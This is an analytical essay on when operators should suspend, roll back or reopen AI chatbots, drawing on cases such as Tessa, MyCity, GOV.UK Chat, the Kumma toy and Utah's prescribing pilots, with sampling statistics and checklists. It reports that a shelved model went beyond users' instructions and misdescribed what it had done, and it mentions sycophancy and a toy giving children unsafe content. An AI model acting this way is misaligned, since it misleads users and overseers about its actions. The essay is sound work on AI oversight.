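The test for blocking a topic, *H* ÷ *V* > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, also works for suspending a whole service if *H* and *V* are measured against whatever users would turn to instead. But the operator has to decide before anyone has measured *p*, the share of answers that are harmful.

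Suppose a service gives 1,000 answers a day and someone posts an alarming screenshot. The operator thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a general fault that makes 50 answers a day harmful. Otherwise the screenshot is a fluke and only one answer a day is harmful. The expected number of harmful answers a day is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 1 = 10.8, so closing for a day is worthwhile only if a harmful answer matters at least about 92 times as much as a good one.

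The figure drops to 19 if the operator then reproduces the fault and becomes sure of it, and rises to 999 if the tests convincingly rule out a general fault. An hour of testing is therefore very useful, and an operator who calls the complainant a liar instead wastes that hour.

The strongest reason to suspend a service on weak evidence is that the harm could be severe. Bad diet advice to someone recovering from anorexia can contribute to a fatal relapse, so a factor of 92 is plausible for Tessa. It is less plausible for a chatbot that gives the wrong rubbish collection day. MyCity was somewhere in between, since its advice could lead a waiter to lose wages or a family to lose their flat.

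If a fault stays within one subject, the operator should block that subject rather than suspend the whole service. But with Tessa, the dangerous subject was food, which is hard to avoid in a service about eating disorders. Maxwell's opening question didn't even mention weight. MyCity gave wrong answers about tips, cash, vouchers and the minimum wage, so a list of blocked subjects would soon have covered most of what business owners wanted to ask.

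The operator should also ask whether reviewers could check the replies until the fault is fixed. A small service can have reviewers approve each reply, but only if they can recognise the fault. Maxwell pointed out that Tessa's advice might sound harmless to most people. A general reviewer would probably have approved a recommendation to lose a pound or two a week, since doctors give many patients the same advice.

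Not knowing the cause is a further reason to suspend the service, because the operator can't tell what else is affected or whether a repair has worked. Cass fixed one answer at a time, and the next bad answer was different. OpenAI, by contrast, could act without a full explanation because it had a version from the previous week that it knew was better.

Rollback is attractive because *V*, which measures how much better a good answer is than its replacement, is tiny when the replacement comes from last week's model. Even moderate harm therefore justifies rolling back. An operator should keep the previous version ready to run and know exactly what is in it. Neither NEDA nor Cass could demonstrate that knowledge.

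Suspension helps less when users have no better alternative. New York's business owners could read the city's website instead. Tessa's users had worse options because the charity was closing its helpline at the same time, although it still offered a screening tool and a map of other resources. This is the strongest objection to closing Yara. Many of its potential users already relied on general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which Braidwood considered worse for the purpose. Closing a careful service doesn't make its users safer if they move to a careless one. Braidwood seems to have recognized this, and released Yara's mode-switching software and templates for stricter limits on popular chatbots.

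Temporary suspension is usually justified when the harm is severe and either reviewers can't judge it or nobody can confine the fault. The remaining conditions matter more for deciding how long the suspension lasts and what the operator offers in the meantime.

### The case for staying open

Adams argued that the city would find the problems and fix them. An adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the bot to MapQuest, an early online map service that made bad mistakes but got much better. The argument has some merit, because no laboratory test covers everything people will type. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy that two days of real use exposed.

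But using a chatbot reveals its faults only if the operator looks for them. New York's weekly report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent responses, while the auditors found some by asking the same question twice. Only about 3 percent of questions in July and August led to a rating. The city could also have continued testing with its own staff, who would have known that the chatbot's advice on tips was illegal.

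Staying open also left some people without accurate answers. If people asked about 1,100 questions a month throughout, they asked about 24,000 over the 22 months. At the auditors' rates, between 1,800 and 3,700 of those questions didn't get an accurate answer, though some got no answer rather than a false one. This is a rough estimate because traffic and accuracy surely varied. Nobody has published a count of the businesses that broke the law as a result.

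Suspending the whole service also deprives users of useful answers. Even on the auditors' figures, at least five in six of MyCity's answers were accurate, and a shopkeeper who needs a licence at midnight may well prefer that to a government website. But the accurate answers looked just like the inaccurate ones. The city's own page told people to double-check everything using the links, which leaves the chatbot useful only as a search engine. Anyone who skips that check has about a one in ten chance of acting on something wrong.

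Warnings have the same weakness, since people learn from them that some answers are wrong but not which ones. MyCity's bot also undermined its warning by recommending its own professional advice, and people tend to believe the reply in front of them over a notice they clicked through earlier. A warning can be reasonable where mistakes do little harm, but the city had known since March 2024 that following its bot could mean breaking the law.

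### What the law requires

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a passenger who booked flights after a grandmother's death. According to the airline's chatbot, customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. A page the chatbot linked to ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission".

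The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of it against another. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

The Air Canada decision makes it riskier to rely on links and small print, though it mentions no warning as explicit as MyCity's. It hardly forces anyone to suspend a chatbot, because each user has to notice the error, show reasonable reliance on it and prove a loss, and an airline can afford many payments of $812. New York's small business commissioner, Kevin Kim, brought up the case at a panel in March 2024 and said, "That can't happen to government." MyCity's chatbot stayed open after the reports about it appeared that same month.

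EU law will go further for high-risk systems. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

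This duty, like the oversight duties in Article 14, starts on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*. The amendment postponing these rules took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the Act's general date of application. The European Parliament research service attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards.

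Even then, many chatbots will fall outside Article 20. The duty also depends on a breach of the Act, so a wrong answer triggers it only if the answer gives the provider reason to suspect a breach. A company in Cass's position would have to tell its customer about a breach but not about every upgrade, and an upgrade caused the problem with Tessa.

### Withholding a release is easier

Suspending a service is different from deciding not to release a model. OpenAI did the latter in September 2026, when it dropped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reported that tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then inaccurately describe what it had done. The company confirmed that the model "didn't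 quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, 2026).

That decision had drawbacks for OpenAI, but no user lost a service, and nobody had followed the model's advice. In such a case, the operator can also take as long as it likes to weigh the evidence. This does not show that a company will be equally willing to switch off a product that people already use every day. The sycophantic update would have been least disruptive to stop on the day the expert testers said it felt off.

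### A procedure for stopping

An operator should settle the following before the service opens, because the people involved will be busy and defensive when something goes wrong.

1. **Who may stop it.** At least one person with the power to stop the service should be on duty whenever it is open, and should be able to act without asking a superior. This person needs to know the subject or have an expert on call. The power shouldn't rest only with whoever launched the service. At the event announcing MyCity's chatbot, Adams called AI "a once-in-a-generation opportunity", and later had to decide whether the chatbot was a failure.

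2. **Control over the supplier.** If another company runs the chatbot, the contract should require notice before any change to how it produces replies, and the operator should have its own switch. Staff should try the switch every few months.

3. **What starts the clock.** One credible example of a reply that could seriously hurt someone is enough, whether it comes from a user, a journalist or a tester with a bad feeling about the model. Good average ratings don't cancel it unless they measure the fault in question.

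4. **How to check it.** Someone finds the exchange in the logs, then asks the same question in 30 different ways and also tries neighbouring subjects. If the fault appears in one attempt out of ten, 30 attempts will find it about 96 percent of the time. At two minutes each, this takes an hour. A clean result doesn't clear the chatbot if the fault may be rarer than that.

5. **What to do about it.** Roll back if an earlier version is known to be safe. Block the subject if the fault stays within it. Switch to approving every reply if enough qualified people are available now. If none of these will work, suspend the service.

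6. **How fast.** Two hours is a sensible limit where someone could die or be badly injured, and one working day where the danger is a fine or lost money. If nobody has decided by then, the service goes offline automatically. Without this rule, delay becomes a decision to stay open that nobody has to defend.

7. **What users see.** The chatbot's page should immediately show where to get help instead, with a staffed phone number if people in crisis use the service. It should also describe the bad advice and give the dates on which the chatbot may have given it.

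NEDA promptly and honestly announced that Tessa "may have given information that was harmful", but didn't tell former users which advice to distrust. New York posted only that the "beta test has ended" and pointed visitors to the city's website. A restaurant owner who had been keeping part of the staff's tips on the bot's advice would not have learned from this that the advice was wrong. If the operator knows who received a dangerous answer, it should write to them directly. Otherwise, it should publish the wrong answers alongside the correct ones for at least a year.

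## Deciding when a service may open, or open again

An operator that closes a chatbot in an emergency often has only one alarming reply to go on. Before opening a chatbot, it has time to let a limited group use the service and have people read the replies. This can show how often the replies are wrong and what kinds of mistakes they contain. Showing that dangerous replies are rare is much harder, because people must read thousands of replies and notice the dangerous ones.

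### What GOV.UK Chat's developers measured

GOV.UK Chat uses guidance on the British government's website to answer questions about services such as tax, benefits and visas. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions in the first pilot. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 in a test version of the government's iPhone app. Staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from the web pilot by hand and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions from the app.

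The share of accurate answers rose from 76 percent in the earliest test to 90 percent in the latest. Subject experts and automated tools both contributed to these scores. Assessors accept an answer only if it meets all the standards for content on GOV.UK. The answers they reject often address only part of a question.

Suppose a parent asks who can get free childcare and how to apply. An answer that explains how to apply but omits the income limit is inaccurate by this standard, and so is one that gives the wrong deadline. A parent who isn't told the limit may waste an evening on a form, but one who is given the wrong deadline may lose months of childcare. Both errors count equally in the 90 percent figure, so it doesn't show how many of the other 10 percent of answers would do harm.

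The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists factual accuracy and factual completeness as separate criteria. If the developers published a score for each, readers could at least see how many answers contain a false statement.

The chatbot answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope. Accuracy means little without this figure, since a chatbot can become more accurate by refusing difficult questions. If 90 percent of its answers are accurate, about 79 percent of questions within its scope get an accurate answer. In the web pilot, some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question, so the developers had the chatbot ask for clarification.

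The pilots also recorded 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an improper reply, and its safeguards stopped all of them. That is a good result, but the count would miss any attempt that got past the safeguards unnoticed. It also doesn't cover wrong answers to honest questions, such as when a parent asks about a deadline and gets the wrong date.

### The release to app users

The developers opened the chatbot to users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity. According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May, and it was performing as well as in the pilot. Trendall (2026) reported in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* that the app then had 563,000 registered users, who have to opt in to use the chatbot.

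This quiet period was a sensible precaution, and the developers could also have used it to review answers manually. Fifteen thousand questions in seven weeks is about 300 a day, so two reviewers could have read every answer at two minutes each. The developers instead use software to monitor live answers and flag possible problems for people to review, which will still work when the audience is much larger.

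In August the service was still "experimental", according to Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). New users see a screen warning that AI can make mistakes, and every answer links to its source. The developers had planned to start testing ways to add the chatbot to the main website later in 2026. Their accounts of the pilots and the launch give no minimum accuracy score or maximum rate of harmful answers for opening the service.

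### How many clean replies are enough

Suppose experts had searched the 1,084 scored pairs for harmful answers and found none. If the true share of harmful replies is *r*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen replies contain none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The operator can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,084 replies, the limit is 0.28 percent. At that rate, the service would give about 40 harmful answers to its first 15,000 questions.

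This assumes that the experts notice every harmful reply. If they notice only a share *c*, the limit rises to 3/(*cn*), and the operator needs a larger sample to reach the same conclusion:

| Harmful rate to rule out | Clean replies needed, if reviewers notice all harmful ones | If they notice 70% | If they notice 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 430 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,300 | 10,000 |
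| 0.01% | 30,000 | 43,000 | 100,000 |

At 180 replies a day, one reviewer needs 17 working days to read 3,000 replies and 56 to read 10,000. Even a small hospital could manage that before opening a service. A reviewer who misses most harmful replies would need more than two years to rule out a harmful-reply rate of 0.01 percent.

The test is also hard to pass. A service with a true rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of producing 3,000 clean replies, so its operator will be tempted to keep drawing new samples until one passes. But a service at the 0.1 percent limit has a 5 percent chance of passing a single test and a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten. The operator should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and publish any failures along with the pass.

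If one of the 3,000 replies is harmful, the operator can't correct it and treat the sample as clean. The upper limit on the rate of harmful replies is then about 0.16 percent. Once the developers change the chatbot, they need a fresh sample from the new version.

A sample with no harmful replies is weak evidence about subjects that rarely come up in it. If 1 percent of questions concern drug doses, a sample of 3,000 replies contains about 30 on that subject, and the rule of three excludes only harmful rates above 10 percent for them. The operator should draw a separate sample for each subject in which mistakes are dangerous. Each sample should include replies from many different conversations, because mistakes within one conversation are often related.

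Pilot users may also differ from the public. People who install a test version of a government app are probably more comfortable with technology than most, and may write clearer questions than someone who has just lost a job and is typing in a second language.

### How Kumma went back on sale

FoloToy, the Singapore company behind the AI teddy bear Kumma, suspended sales and resumed them within two weeks. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), published on 13 November by the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, had described tests in which the bear discussed sexual fetishes and explained where to find knives and how to light matches. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model was the bear's default, cut off FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

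In its statement on resuming sales, FoloToy listed three steps: an internal safety audit, stronger content moderation and child-safety safeguards, and new rules deployed through its cloud system. FoloToy's later post, *Building AI Toys for Families*, adds that the company tightened the limits on topics and that customers can't change these protections.

In the first statement, FoloToy mentions no outside test and gives no number of test conversations. In the later post, it cites a retest in which PIRG found the bear "better behaved". This is some evidence of improvement, because PIRG had found the original faults and had no reason to flatter the company. But a bear that explains how to light matches in one conversation out of 20 instead of every time is also better behaved, and it would still be unsafe for a child.

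The bear's model had apparently changed as well. AFP reported that FoloToy said on its website that Kumma now ran on Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. At about the same time, Futurism found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the models customers could choose for the bear, so OpenAI seemed to have restored access. Retesting the bear with one model gives only weak evidence of how it will behave with the others.

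FoloToy argues that its rules keep children safe whichever model is running. This is plausible for a rule that blocks a few obvious words, but models phrase things differently, so a filter that catches one model's description of a fetish may miss another's. The company should have tested each model separately.

FoloToy had enough time to test properly. Three people who each read 180 replies a day would get through 3,240 in six days. That would be enough to rule out a harmful-reply rate of 0.1 percent for one model, if all the replies were clean and the readers missed nothing. In February 2026, a letter from the U.S. Senate (2026) still asked FoloToy to clarify its answers to questions from December.

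### Utah's staged approach

Utah has set out in much more detail what a company must do before its AI may act alone. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using an AI system to renew prescriptions there. The system asks the patient about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses, then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

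The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) requires physicians to check the first 250 patients' prescription renewals before the pharmacy receives them, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Physicians then check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Doctronic must report how often physicians agree with the system, but the draft sets no minimum rate.

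The state later tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before the system can send renewals in that group directly to a pharmacy, and the state must also approve the change. This is a clear improvement, because 250 prescriptions spread across the system's 191 drugs would average fewer than two per drug.

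Two later pilots have numerical thresholds. Legion Health's system renews psychiatric medicines. Nolla Health's prescribes creams and gels for mild acne and is the first in Utah to issue initial prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

| | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pharmacy gets the prescription | A physician reviews the first 250 requests | Two physicians review every prescription |
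| Agreement needed to advance | Over 98% | At least 95% over hundreds of cases, with no missed safety stops |
| Next stage | Physicians review the next 1,000 afterwards, with over 99% agreement | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, afterwards |
| Long term | A random sample each month | At least 10% each month |

Even with a threshold of 98 percent, 250 cases can't establish very much. Legion's system passes with four disagreements, and its true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 3.6 percent. Even if physicians find no harmful renewals among the 250, the true rate of harmful renewals could be as high as 1.2 percent by the rule of three. That may be tolerable for acne cream, but not for apixaban, a drug on Doctronic's list that prevents strokes and can cause serious bleeding.

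### What Doctronic's first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the physician wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97 percent of cases.

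Whether this would be good enough depends on how the state counts agreement. At 91 percent, Doctronic's system would fail both thresholds in the table, while at 97 percent it would pass Nolla's but still fail Legion's. The 97 percent figure is too generous because the second physician reviewed only cases the first had questioned, which could raise agreement but never lower it. A fairer test would also give the second physician some of the renewals the first had accepted.

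Slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation report that physicians agreed with the system as often as with one another. This is reassuring, because the disagreements with the system may partly reflect differences in style. But the physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information its system had gathered. If the system never asked about a new symptom, the physician may have had no reason to object.

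The system was also often too cautious. Physicians thought 31 percent of the cases it passed to them did not need their review, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune it to approve more. State officials welcomed the caution and were in no hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The count of 250 should restart after any such tuning, because the earlier agreement rates would come from a more cautious system.

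In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the agreement only after it was made, recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, pointing out that a physician still reviewed every renewal. That defence is reasonable if the physicians catch most bad renewals, but agreement rates can't show whether they do.

The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It has since begun an independent evaluation, and the American College of Physicians wants any move to automatic renewals to be supported by it. Seven months after the launch, physicians were still approving every renewal, so there was no evidence yet of how the system performs without them. Utah nevertheless added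 three more health AI pilots in October, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*.

### A checklist for opening

The first two conditions apply mainly to a service that is returning after a suspension, and the other three to any opening.

1. The operator knows what caused the fault and can show that the repair removes it, for example by switching the repair off and watching the fault return. If nobody knows the cause, the service should reopen only with an earlier version that experts have tested, or with a qualified person approving every reply.

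2. Testers have asked every question that failed, along with paraphrases that the developers haven't seen. They repeat each one until they have made 300 attempts, none of which should produce a bad reply. If customers can choose between models, each model needs its own 300.

3. The operator has measured its reviewers' catch rate with planted errors. It then uses that rate to decide how many clean replies it needs, both overall and for each dangerous subject.

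4. The first users are few enough for reviewers to read every reply, or at least every reply on the dangerous subjects. The operator admits more people only after an agreed number of replies, and not because a launch date has arrived.

5. The operator has written down what will close the service again. In Utah's acne pilot, a severe adverse event returns every prescription to human review. For less serious harm, the operator can set a number. Suppose it will accept a harmful rate of 0.1 percent and has reviewers read 500 random replies a day. If they notice 70 percent of the harmful ones, they should find two or three a week. A service exactly at the limit would produce six or more in only about 4 percent of weeks, so the operator could close it at six.
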